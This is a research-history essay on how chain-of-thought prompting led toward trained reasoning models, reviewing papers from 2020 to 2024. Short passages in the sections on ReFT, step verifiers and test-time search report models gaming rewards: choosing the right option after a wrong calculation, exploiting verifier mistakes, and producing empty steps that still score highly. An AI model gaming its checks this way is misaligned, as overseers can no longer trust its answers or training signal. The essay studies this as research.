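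This table is probably the best evidence in either paper for the easy-discovery view. Several ordinary prompts, including the single word "First", raised the model's accuracy above 70%, so the AI Dungeon players probably hadn't needed to find one particular phrase. But the sentence about splitting the problem into steps comes from a 2021 paper by Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell, who had used it on GPT-3 without measuring its effect across a range of tasks. The idea was in print for over a year before anyone published a figure like 72% for it.

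OpenAI's training data for text-davinci-002 ran to June 2021, so the model can't have existed when the AI Dungeon players were at work. Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3 on MultiArith. Its accuracy with steps also rose as the model got larger, while its accuracy without steps stayed almost flat. The 2020 model therefore had some of the ability, which agrees with the transcripts, but the famous jumps in score came from a later model.

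### Harder tasks, October 2022

Both papers relied heavily on arithmetic, where there was good reason to expect steps to help. In October 2022, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, including Jason Wei, tested chain-of-thought prompting on less favorable tasks in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*. BIG-Bench is a large collection of tests from many researchers, and Suzgun's team chose 23 of its tasks on which earlier language models had not beaten the average human rater. With worked steps in the prompt, PaLM beat that average on 10 of the 23 and Codex on 17.

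The average rater is a modest standard, and Codex still fell short of it on six tasks. But the team had chosen these tasks because models did badly on them, and much of that apparent weakness turned out to come from how people had prompted the models. Professionals running standard tests had underestimated the same models for months.

### What the papers added to the 2020 posts

By the end of 2022 anyone could look up how much writing out steps helped, on which tasks and in which models. The papers printed prompts that others could copy, and Kojima and colleagues released their code. The name "chain of thought" also made the effect easier to search for. In 2021, a researcher would have had to search for a particular example, such as a dialogue with an anime wolf character, to find out whether others had seen the effect.

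Neither paper describes how to train a reasoning model, whether by rewarding it for good steps or by getting it to write them out unprompted. Wei and colleagues stated that they had fine-tuned no models, and the May paper's method was a sentence added to the prompt. The models wrote out their steps because of the prompt, and the effect did not carry over to a new conversation without one. Wei and colleagues did say that writing enough worked solutions by hand to fine-tune a model might be too expensive, and suggested that synthetic data could solve this problem. They also mentioned generating several chains of thought and scoring each with a verifier, an idea they credited to earlier work. These remarks take up a few lines in the discussion and the appendix.

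The two papers contained no method for training models to reason, so if they sped up the arrival of reasoning models, they must have done so mainly by showing laboratories that large models already had an ability worth training. A laboratory that knew PaLM could solve 57% of grade-school math problems had more reason to spend money on reasoning than one that believed it could solve 18%.

Neither team seems to have seen any danger in this. The conference where both papers appeared asked researchers whether they had discussed possible harms to society. Wei and colleagues answered that they expected none as a direct result of their work, but cautioned that the steps a model writes are not always factual. Kojima and colleagues discussed biases that models pick up from their training data. Elsewhere in their paper, they hoped it would help in "accelerating not just logical reasoning research"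 but also the discovery of other broad abilities in language models.

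## How much written steps add, and why

How much a technique improves models limits how much publishing it can speed up the field. The 2022 score gains on grade-school word problems don't by themselves show how much ordinary progress the prompt replaced. Developers usually improve models by spending more on training, so one way to measure the prompt's value is to work out how much extra training would have had the same effect.

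### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made this comparison for chain-of-thought prompting and more than a dozen other ways of improving a model after its initial training. Their unit is the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model that used an amount of computation C in training, and measure how well it does with the technique. Then estimate C′, the amount of training computation that a model would need to do equally well without the technique. The gain is

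$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

If the gain is 5, a developer would have to spend five times as much computation on training to match the technique.

Davidson's team ran no experiments of their own. For chain-of-thought prompting, they reused Wei and colleagues' PaLM scores and looked for cases where a smaller model with steps beat a larger one without them. On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 29.9% with steps, while the 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 17.9% without them. Google had trained every size of PaLM on the same 780 billion tokens, so the larger model took about nine times as much computation to train. The prompt more than made up for that roughly ninefold difference in size and computation.

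Written steps also helped as much as making the model about 9 times larger on a second set of word problems and on the questions about sport. On the last-letter puzzle, the 8-billion-parameter model with steps beat the largest model without them, so the gain was equivalent to making the model more than 67 times larger. The gain was smaller on the other tests.

For comparison, the team used uncertain public estimates to put GPT-4's training computation at roughly ten times that of GPT-3.5. On word problems, then, the prompt helped about as much as moving to the next generation of models, and it needed no training. But the worked solutions in the prompts were up to ten times as long as the bare answers, so the team estimated that answering took up to ten times as much computation.

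Most of the techniques on their list scored above 5, so the size of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting doesn't stand out. OpenAI's verifier for GSM8K scored more than 26, but it needed extra training and about 200 times as much computation per answer. Chain-of-thought prompting was unusual because it needed no extra training and helped with several kinds of problem.

### A much lower second estimate

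Davidson and colleagues themselves give two reasons why the figure of 9 is probably too high. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size. With more text, it would have done better without written steps, and the prompt would have looked less valuable. People who introduce a technique also tend to report the tests that make it look good.

A large gain can also mean that extra training doesn't help on a particular test. This seems true of the last-letter puzzle, which even the largest PaLM nearly always failed without written steps. Almost any method that solved the puzzle would show a very large gain, so the 67 is a poor guide to how useful the prompt was in general.

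In an appendix the team made a second estimate from results that Lanham and colleagues had published in 2023 for a different family of models, which they expected to be less undertrained than PaLM. They assumed that accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, and fitted that line between 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. With a line between two sizes, the gain works out as

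$$\text{CEG} = \left(\frac{175}{52}\right)^{a/b},$$

where *a* is the number of points the 52-billion-parameter model gains by writing steps, and *b* is the number it would gain by growing to 175 billion. If the two are equal, the steps are worth a 3.4-fold increase in training.

On seven of the eight tests the result was between 1.2 and 2. The lowest was for MMLU, a broad exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, where a gain of 1.2 means that the steps improved the score about 15% as much as using the larger model did. The eighth test, AQuA, consists of algebra problems and is the only one that is mainly mathematics. The larger model did worse on it than the smaller one, so *b* was negative and the formula gave a meaningless 0.05. Yet chain-of-thought prompting raised the larger model's score on AQuA by more than ten points, more than on any of the other tests.

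If developers increase their training computation fourfold every year, a ninefold gain is worth roughly 1.6 years of growth (log 9 / log 4). A twofold gain is worth about six months, and a 1.2-fold gain about seven weeks. If the 2022 papers had been the only way to learn the trick, they would have brought performance on word problems forward by about a year and a half and performance on general exams by weeks or months. The real effect must have been smaller, because some people already knew the trick and others would have found it.

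This calculation measures only the gain from the prompt. If the main effect of the papers was to persuade laboratories to train models on written steps, the compute-equivalent gain from a prompt is a poor measure of how much the papers mattered.

### Which tasks benefit

Davidson's two estimates differ partly because they come from different kinds of test. To study this systematically in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) went through all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers on the same model and test, with 1,218 comparisons in total. If a paper had tried several prompts, they used the best one for each method.

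Writing out steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without. The team didn't count the gains as a success for the prompt, because a model that writes steps also uses more computation. A fair comparison would give the same amount of computation to another method, such as making several attempts.

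They then ran their own tests on 20 sets of problems with 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several open models. The table gives average scores, in percent, for prompts with no worked examples.

| Kind of task | Direct answer | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 45.2 | 56.1 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Reasoning about everyday or written material | 58.3 | 60.3 |
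| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 |

The mathematics row understates the effect on mathematics problems because it includes GPQA, a set of hard science questions on which many of the models scored in the twenties with or without steps. The gain on GSM8K was as large as 66.9 points.

Most of the gain on knowledge questions also came from mathematics. The team split the MMLU questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response, and those with one accounted for up to 95% of the total gain. In the three categories at the bottom of the table, the team ran 182 comparisons, each of one model on one test. The written steps made a statistically significant difference in 59 of them, and 26 of those 59 were on MMLU or its harder successor.

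To find out what the steps were doing, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. In one of their problems, a woman says there were 48 people, and a friend says this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. The researchers had models write the plan as a short computer program. The model then answered straight away, worked through the program step by step, or passed it to a Python interpreter to run.

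On many of the tests, most of the benefit came from carrying out a plan rather than from having one, and the interpreter usually carried it out better than the model. Written steps seem to help mainly by letting a model keep track of a calculation, which would explain why they do so little for questions about common sense. Not every puzzle works like a calculation, though. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) found that chain-of-thought prompting brought GPT-4 and two other models no overall gain on tests of abstract patterns.

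The AI Dungeon players were trying to get a model to multiply, and the effect of written steps is easiest to see on that kind of task, so their discovery needed less luck than it might seem. But a researcher who tried written steps in 2021 on a test of knowledge or common sense would probably have seen a change of a point or two, and had little reason to look further.

### Asking for steps that the model already writes

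Sprague and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1, Meta's open model of 2024, write out steps by default on reasoning problems. To measure direct answers, the team had to tell models to answer immediately. Their figures therefore measure the benefit of writing steps rather than the benefit of asking for them, since asking adds nothing if a model writes the steps anyway.

The wording of the prompt had also stopped mattering much. The team tested four well-known prompts that ask for written steps, including "Let's think step by step", on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and found little difference on average across seven sets of problems. Including worked examples in the prompt also made little difference to which tasks benefited from written steps.

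Outside mathematics, the old sentence could make a model's answers worse. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions? (2024)*, researchers added it to questions about how people judge the behavior of robots. GPT-4 sometimes gave its reasons before its score, sometimes after, and sometimes not at all. When the researchers insisted on reasons first, its scores matched people's judgments less well than they had with no such request.

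The 2022 papers lost much of their value as instructions for users within about two years, because developers had trained their models to write out steps by default. This fits the acceleration view if developers learned from the papers that writing out steps was worthwhile, but it fits the easy-discovery view just as well if they would have trained models on worked solutions anyway, because that is how people write out mathematics.

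### Why one pass is not enough

Written steps help most on tasks where each operation needs the result of the one before. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many such operations it can do in one pass. Wider layers let the model do more operations at once, but that doesn't help when they have to happen in order.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, using a task that amounts to following five cards through a series of shuffles. They trained some transformers from scratch to give only the final arrangement and others to write the arrangement after every shuffle. The models that wrote the steps solved the task, while accuracy without the steps mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from one to five.

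Steps also give a model more to learn from, so as a control the researchers trained other models to predict the intermediate arrangements without getting them back as text. These models had the same extra information and still failed. The steps helped because they let a model read an earlier result and continue from it.

The proof behind the experiment describes a transformer that simulates a circuit one logic gate at a time. Suppose the circuit takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, flips *a*, and then checks whether the flipped *a* and *b* are both 1. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the model writes 1 for the flipped *a*. On its next pass it reads that 1 together with *b* and writes the answer, 1. In general, a transformer of fixed depth that writes T tokens can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can, so it can handle a larger circuit by writing more tokens, without additional layers.

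Li and colleagues use this to explain why rows of dots didn't help in Wei and colleagues' experiment. A dot doesn't record the output of any gate, so the next pass has nothing to continue from.

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much different numbers of written steps add to what a model can compute, given an input of *n* tokens. The table lists the step counts for an input of 1,000 tokens.

| Steps allowed | For 1,000 tokens | What the transformer can do |
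|---|---|---|
| log *n* | about 10 | Little or nothing more than with no steps |
| *n* | 1,000 | Imitate any machine that reads its input once and remembers one of a fixed number of states |
| *n*² | 1,000,000 | Also tell whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another |
| any fixed power of *n* | depends on the power | Solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of *n* |

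In 2020, a Twitter user tried GPT-3 on parity, an odd-or-even problem that a machine with only two states can solve. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can't solve parity in one pass once the strings are long enough. The Twitter user had found a way around this limit years before anyone proved it in this form, by using a notation that takes the digits in pairs.

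Most of the other results rest on conjectures that computer scientists believe but have not proved. The transformers are also somewhat idealized. Merrill and Sabharwal assume a simplified form of attention, a small change to how the layers rescale their inputs, and numerical precision that grows with the length of the text. Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length.

### What the theory implies about discovery

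These results support the easy-discovery view, because the limit comes from the transformer itself. Every laboratory building large language models used transformers, so they all had the same problem with long calculations, and letting the model write out its steps was an obvious remedy. Nye and colleagues started from this problem when they developed scratchpads in 2021. The advantage didn't depend on Google's data or on a particular sentence in the prompt.

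It was also cheap to look for. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million, which only a few companies could pay, and point out that a much larger group can improve a finished model. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could try a new prompt, and the more people try, the less any one discovery matters.

The theory can't show when someone would have noticed, though. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 2021 proof by Pérez and colleagues that a transformer with intermediate outputs can imitate a general computer, though the transformer's design differs from GPT-3's. So a form of the argument was in print before Wei and colleagues published. But the proof didn't show whether GPT-3, trained only to predict text, would use the extra space well if asked to. Merrill and Sabharwal, like Li, wrote after the 2022 experiments to explain a method that was already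 popular.

The theory is also backwards about model size if it's read as a forecast about prompting. In Li's experiments, written steps helped most in transformers with few layers, which can do the least in one pass. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, small models gained nothing or got worse. The results differ because Li's team trained their models to write correct steps, while Wei's team only prompted theirs, and a small model without that training makes too many mistakes along the way. Small models trained to write the steps could therefore benefit from them before models were large enough for the prompt to work. Nye and colleagues had already trained models to write steps in 2021, so the approach that led to reasoning models was possible before the two 2022 papers on the prompt.

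## From prompts to training: the research that followed, 2022 to 2024

In March 2022, two months after the first version of Wei and colleagues' paper, a Google team had a model write many chains of thought for each question and compared the answers. The same month, a team at Stanford and Google trained a model on chains the model had written itself. Over the next two years, other groups added verifiers that checked every step and reinforcement learning that rewarded whole chains.

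All of these methods start from written steps. Worked examples in a prompt are one source of these, but scratchpads and the written solutions in GSM8K already existed in 2021. If the later methods would have worked as well from those, the prompting papers mattered less to reasoning models than the order of publication suggests.

### Voting among many chains

In their tests, Wei and colleagues had the model write one chain of thought per question. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used the same prompts but had the model choose its tokens partly at random, so that each run produced a different chain. They ran each question 40 times and took the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it.

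The MultiArith problem with 42 red apples, 7 green ones and 9 eaten can serve as an example. Suppose the model writes five chains:

| Chain | Answer |
|---|---|
| 42 + 7 = 49, then 49 − 9 = 40 | 40 |
| 42 + 7 + 9 = 58 | 58 |
| 42 − 9 = 33, then 33 + 7 = 40 | 40 |
| 42 − 7 − 9 = 26 | 26 |
| 7 + 42 = 49, then 49 − 9 = 40 | 40 |

The answer 40 wins with three of the five votes. The three chains that reached it took different routes, and the two wrong chains made different errors.

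Voting works because of that scatter. Suppose each chain is right 40% of the time, independently of the others. If no two wrong chains agree, two right chains out of five are enough to win, and the chance of getting at least two is

$$1 - 0.6^5 - 5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6^4 \approx 66\%.$$

If the wrong chains all make the same mistake, the right answer needs three votes, and its chance of winning drops to about 32%, which is lower than with a single chain.

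In practice, the wrong answers mostly differed from one another. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM and from 60.1% to 78.0% for Codex, though each answer took 40 times as much computation. PaLM gained less than two points on CommonsenseQA, and the 20-billion-parameter UL2 rose only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K.

The team also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that chain. This gave 74.1% accuracy, about the same as a plain count, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its good and bad solutions. This is one reason researchers kept training separate verifiers to judge which chains to trust.

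Self-consistency is the closest descendant of the January paper. Six of its eight authors had worked on that paper, and they reused its eight arithmetic examples. But voting among sampled answers doesn't depend on the prompt. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned a DeepMind model on GSM8K's written solutions. The model's error rate on the test problems was 41.1% with a single answer and 22.3% with a vote among 96. OpenAI's 2021 verifier had also chosen among many sampled solutions, so anyone who had read that work needed only a small change to pick the most common answer instead.

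### STaR: training a model on its own working

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", wanted a model that was good at writing steps without paying people to write thousands of solutions. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The method is a loop:

1. Put a few questions with written reasoning in the prompt (ten, for CommonsenseQA), and have the model answer every question in a large training set the same way.
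2. Keep the chains that end in the right answer and discard the rest.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the chains that remain.
4. Have the improved model answer the training questions again, and repeat until the score stops rising.

The method assumes that a chain with a right answer is usually better than one with a wrong answer, and it does not check the steps.

The loop eventually stalls, because the model never learns from questions it always gets wrong. The team's remedy, "rationalization", was to give the model the right answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that led to it. One example in their prompt asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, marks "grocery cart" as correct, and explains that the answer should be the place where grocery items go before checkout. When the model produced such reasoning, the team deleted the hint and trained on the rest, as though the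 model had found the answer unaided.

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, examples with answers only | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-J, examples with steps | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| GPT-J, STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-J, STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |
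| GPT-3, fine-tuned on answers only | 73.0 | not given |

On CommonsenseQA, the loop brought GPT-J almost level with a model 30 times its size. The comparison slightly favours STaR, because the team ran the loop until the score levelled off and reported its best result. On GSM8K, STaR scored 10.7%, which is nearly double the score from answer-only training but still very poor.

Worked steps in the prompt raised GPT-J's GSM8K score by only a tenth of a point, as Wei and colleagues would have predicted for a small model, but training it on the poor chains it produced still tripled the score. GPT-J also did badly at addition when given only examples, getting two-digit sums right less than 1% of the time. After one round of training with rationalization it got 32% right, and after 16 rounds it averaged 89.5% when adding numbers of one to five digits, against 76.3% for a model trained without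 steps. A researcher could therefore have discovered that this training works on a model where the prompt looked useless. GPT-2, however, was too weak for the loop to get started even on arithmetic.

### How STaR relates to reinforcement learning

STaR looks like ordinary fine-tuning, but the team showed that it approximates reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. Let the reward be 1 if the model's answer ŷ matches the correct answer y, and 0 otherwise. The total expected reward over all training questions is then

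$$J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\right].$$

Basic reinforcement learning raises the probability of each chain in proportion to its reward. A chain that ends in a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 and doesn't change the model, so discarding it, as STaR does, has the same effect. In March 2022 there was therefore a public method for rewarding a language model for chains of thought that end in the right answer. OpenAI and DeepSeek later did this on a far larger scale.

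The team noticed at once that the loop also keeps chains that reach the right answer by luck. With five options, a guess is right about 20% of the time. Some of the chains it kept only restated the question ("the answer must be something that…") and then named an option. Sampling more chains at random to try to solve more problems made things worse, because it produced more right answers preceded by nonsense. On addition, the model's scratchpads gradually became meaningless.

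Two other methods built on the loop. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), V-STaR also used the wrong solutions, to train a verifier, and Quiet-STaR trained a model to write a short private rationale alongside every token it predicts, in text on any subject.

### What STaR started from

Zelikman and colleagues credit the loop to Expert Iteration, a 2017 reinforcement learning method in which a fast "apprentice" imitates a slower "expert" and then helps to make a better expert. They credit rationalization to a 2019 study by Nazneen Rajani and others, who had collected people's written explanations for CommonsenseQA. They say their addition experiments copy Nye and colleagues' scratchpads. To argue that steps in a prompt improve accuracy, they cite the scratchpad paper and the chain-of-thought paper together.

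STaR took the ten CommonsenseQA questions in its prompt from Wei and colleagues, with the reasoning slightly edited. Its abstract also uses their phrase "chain-of-thought", in quotation marks. These were real contributions, but easy to replace. Rajani's explanations covered the same dataset, and ten of them could have started STaR's training loop, while GSM8K came with its own solutions.

The two-month gap is weak evidence either way. The January paper may have prompted the work, which then went quickly, or the team may already have been working from scratchpads and added the new examples late. Yuhuai Wu, one of the two lead authors, also had a post at Google Research, where Wei worked. He could have heard of the technique before January, in which case publication made little difference to him.

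### Rewarding the answer or each step

Some chains of thought reached correct answers by luck, which raised the question of whether training should reward the final answer or the reasoning steps. Outcome rewards are easier to provide, but they also reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Process rewards take more work because someone has to judge the steps.

Uesato and colleagues compared the two on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. They counted wrong final answers and had people check 200 correctly answered problems per model for faulty steps. They also compared starting points. Some models began from a prompt with five worked examples and never saw another written solution, while others were first fine-tuned on GSM8K's roughly 7,000 solutions.

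The table gives error rates in percent. In the first four rows, the final answer is chosen by a vote among 96 of the model's answers. In the last three, a verifier helps choose among them and also supplies the reward in training.

| Starting point | Further training | Wrong answers | Faulty steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-example prompt | None | 41.5 | not measured |
| Five-example prompt | STaR's loop | 23.5 | 19.8 |
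| GSM8K solutions | None | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| GSM8K solutions | STaR's loop | 20.2 | 12.1 |
| Five-example prompt | Verifier trained on outcomes | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| GSM8K solutions | Verifier trained on outcomes | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K solutions | Verifier trained on steps | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Rewarding only the final answer produced correct answers about as often as imitating human solutions did, but the reasoning was worse. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and answered 12, which is right. The team says it chose an especially bad example, and its figures for faulty steps are noisy because the raters often disagreed. The gap between 3.4% and 3.8% is too small to be meaningful, but the gap between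 19.8% and 3.4% is too large to be noise.

A verifier trained only on final answers also learned to judge individual steps. Its judgments matched human labels for those steps 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The team's explanation is that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the final answer in one go. They warned that this may hold only in mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right number.

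Five examples plus reinforcement learning came close to what 7,000 written solutions achieved, which is the most direct evidence on whether anyone needed the prompt. A laboratory that had GSM8K but had never heard of chain-of-thought prompting could have achieved a similar result, with slightly fewer errors, by training on its written solutions. The prompt saved the work of writing those solutions, which take hundreds of tokens per question, while an answer label takes one to four. That saving would matter most in subjects where nobody has written thousands of solutions.

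### Let's Verify Step by Step

OpenAI repeated the comparison in May 2023 at a larger scale and with harder problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and models fine-tuned from GPT-4. The team worked only on the verifier. One fixed model wrote all the solutions, and they chose not to train it with reinforcement learning, which they described as a natural next step.

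People marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. For most of the project, the researchers showed them solutions that the current verifier rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because those revealed where the verifier went wrong. This work produced PRM800K, a public set of 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

The verifier learned to predict the label of each step. To score a whole solution, the team multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct. A solution whose three steps score 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95 gets about 0.92. If the last step scores 0.20, the total falls to about 0.19, so one bad step is enough to give a solution a low score. This is Gwern's toy model, except that each step has its own probability and the mistakes are now visible.

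The generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and the verifier picked one. This setup solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. On fresh questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the step-trained verifier got 72.9% right overall, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

Those two verifiers learned from different data, which could account for some of the difference between them. The team therefore trained small verifiers on identical solutions, with the large verifier doing the labelling instead of people. Supervising the steps worked better at every amount of data. The team thinks Uesato and colleagues saw no difference because they had fewer than 10,000 step labels, too few for the advantage to show.

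Lightman and colleagues open by crediting the scratchpad paper and both 2022 prompting papers for step-by-step solutions. They used prompting only to get solutions with one step per line. They prompted the model with a few examples, kept the solutions with right answers and fine-tuned on them once. This is a single round of STaR's loop, though the team says its only purpose was to teach the format. The verifier was OpenAI's own idea from 2021, and Karl Cobbe, Vineet Kosaraju and John Schulman worked on both projects. Of all the papers in this line of research, this is probably the one that would have appeared even without the published work on prompting.

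### Second thoughts about scoring steps

Human labels were the main expense, and researchers soon found ways to avoid them. *PRO-Step* (2026) names two methods that label steps automatically, Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM. Both judge a step by having the model finish the solution from that point many times. If six of eight attempts reach the right answer after step two, but only one of eight does after step three, then step three probably contains the mistake. These process labels are built from outcomes, so the two kinds of reward are less distinct than they first seemed.

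Step verifiers had a more serious problem as a source of rewards. They are models too, and a model trained against one can learn to exploit its mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) concludes that relying on them naively as the main reward is a bad idea, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises the same problem and proposes having a program do the checking instead. A theoretical paper, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), also weakens the case for collecting step labels. It proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from steps by at most a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps. If outcome rewards did worse in experiments, the training algorithm would be the likely cause.

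These papers came later. In 2023, a reader of the public literature would reasonably have bet on step-by-step verifiers as the way to better reasoning. If the published research influenced laboratories, it pushed them towards a more elaborate method than rewarding correct answers.

### Reinforcement learning on whole chains

Luong, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance (2024) used a simpler method in *ReFT*. They first fine-tuned a model on questions with worked chains, usually for two passes through the data, then trained it using only questions and final answers. The model wrote a chain, a program extracted the answer, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong number and 0 for no answer. Proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then adjusted the model in small steps.

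STaR discards wrong chains, whereas proximal policy optimization learns from them as well as from correct ones. It estimates the expected reward and makes chains that fall short of that estimate less likely.

The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that CodeLLAMA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, solved with each method. The model wrote its steps either in sentences or as a short Python program that a computer then ran.

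| Training | Steps in sentences | Steps as a program |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on given chains | 43.6 | 63.7 |
| Adding the model's own correct chains, once | 45.1 | 68.0 |
| Adding the model's own correct chains, continuously | 44.7 | 67.9 |
| Reinforcement learning (ReFT) | 53.3 | 75.3 |

Reinforcement learning had a smaller advantage with Galactica, a second open model. When Galactica wrote its steps in sentences, reinforcement learning gave 48.1% and continuous self-training 47.8%. The general pattern still agrees with *Agent Q* (2024), which reports that methods that filter and imitate tend to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly in reasoning.

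The training was slow and fragile. It ran for 300 passes over the data, compared with 40 for the fine-tuning baseline, and accuracy fell to zero when the team removed a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

On multiple-choice problems, the model also learned to get rewards despite wrong calculations. In one problem, it had to find the area of a rhombus with diagonals of 18 and 22 cm, which is half their product, or 198. It multiplied wrongly and got 172, which wasn't among the options, but chose C anyway. C was 198, so it received the full reward. When the team removed the options and asked for a number, reinforcement learning again beat fine-tuning, by 42.2% to 37.3%.

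ReFT used chain-of-thought prompting as a source of data. The team generated the chains for the warm-up by giving GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, a few worked examples, and they cite Wei and colleagues for the method. This was a convenience for GSM8K, which has its own solutions, and the reinforcement learning used no written steps except the model's own. The experiments ran on eight graphics processors, which many university groups could have afforded. Neither the hardware nor the data explains why this paper came out in 2024 and not in 2022.

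### Spending more computation on the answer

Voting and verifiers both improve answers by using more computation on each question. In August 2024, a month before o1 came out, Snell, Lee and colleagues at Berkeley and Google DeepMind published *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, which examined how best to use that computation. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 MATH problems.

The team tried two approaches. In the first, a step verifier guided a search. The model wrote several possible first steps, kept the best ones, wrote several continuations of each, and so on. In the second, the model wrote an answer and then revised it repeatedly, with its earlier attempts in view. Asking existing models to correct themselves mostly didn't work, so the team fine-tuned a model to do it, using sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one.

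Revision is the closest method in this literature to what o1 does, but it was unreliable. The model had seen only wrong attempts in training, so it changed about 38% of its correct answers to wrong ones. The team had to add a vote or a verifier to choose the best attempt in the sequence.

The team sorted the questions into five groups by how often the model solved them. Revision alone worked best on easy questions, and a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked best on harder ones. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the usual approach of sampling many answers and picking the best, while using as little as a quarter of the computation. But the team judged difficulty from 2,048 sample answers per question and left that computation out of the total, so nobody could have achieved the saving in practice.

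They also compared extra computation at answer time with a bigger model. Suppose a developer could train a model 14 times larger, or keep the small one and spend the same total amount on longer answers. The small model can then use this many times its normal computation on each answer:

$$14 + 3 \times \frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{inference}}} \times 13,$$

where the two *D*s are the number of tokens in training and the number the model will write in use. If it will write 0.16 tokens for every training token, the factor is about 258. If it will write 22, the factor is about 16. With light use, the small model beat the large one on easy and medium questions. With heavy use or hard questions, the larger model was usually better. On the hardest fifth of the questions, extra computation achieved almost nothing by any method.

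Search also exposed weaknesses in the verifier. With a large budget, it found solutions that the verifier rated highly even though they ended in empty, repetitive steps or were only one or two steps long. The team found the labels in PRM800K, the largest public dataset of step judgments, largely ineffective. They suspect that a verifier trained on GPT-4's solutions doesn't transfer to PaLM 2's. They trained theirs with Math-Shepherd's automatic labels instead.

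Snell and colleagues took their search candidates from a model prompted with a few examples, but they drew more on OpenAI's verifiers and on work on self-correction from 2023 and 2024. By then researchers already accepted that reasoning steps help, and it is hard to separate the influence of the January 2022 paper from that of later work.

### What was missing in August 2024

By the summer of 2024, published research described most of the components of a reasoning model. A model could start from a handful of worked examples, or from written solutions, and improve by training on its own correct chains of thought. Reinforcement learning with only a right-or-wrong reward outperformed fine-tuning. More computation at answer time improved accuracy on problems that were not too hard for the model.

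None of these papers had combined these techniques on a leading model. Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model, and the ByteDance team used models a tenth of that size. ReFT's best result on GSM8K, with a verifier choosing among 100 programs, was 81.2%, while GPT-4 scored 97% with careful prompting and no such training. Lightman and colleagues used GPT-4 but did no reinforcement learning. An outsider could have seen that the method improved weak models and still doubted that it would help a strong one. In early 2024, DeepSeek published a stronger mathematics model that scored 88% on GSM8K but was still well behind GPT-4. That work introduced GRPO, the training algorithm DeepSeek later used for R1.

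None of them had shown that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write longer chains for harder problems, or to notice a mistake halfway through and go back. Snell and colleagues got a model to revise only by building training examples of revision by hand. Nearly all the evidence also came from math problems whose answers a program can check. Snell and colleagues end their paper by proposing to feed the results of long test-time computation back into the model's training and repeat the cycle, but they leave this to future work.

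## Building reasoning models: o1 and the replications

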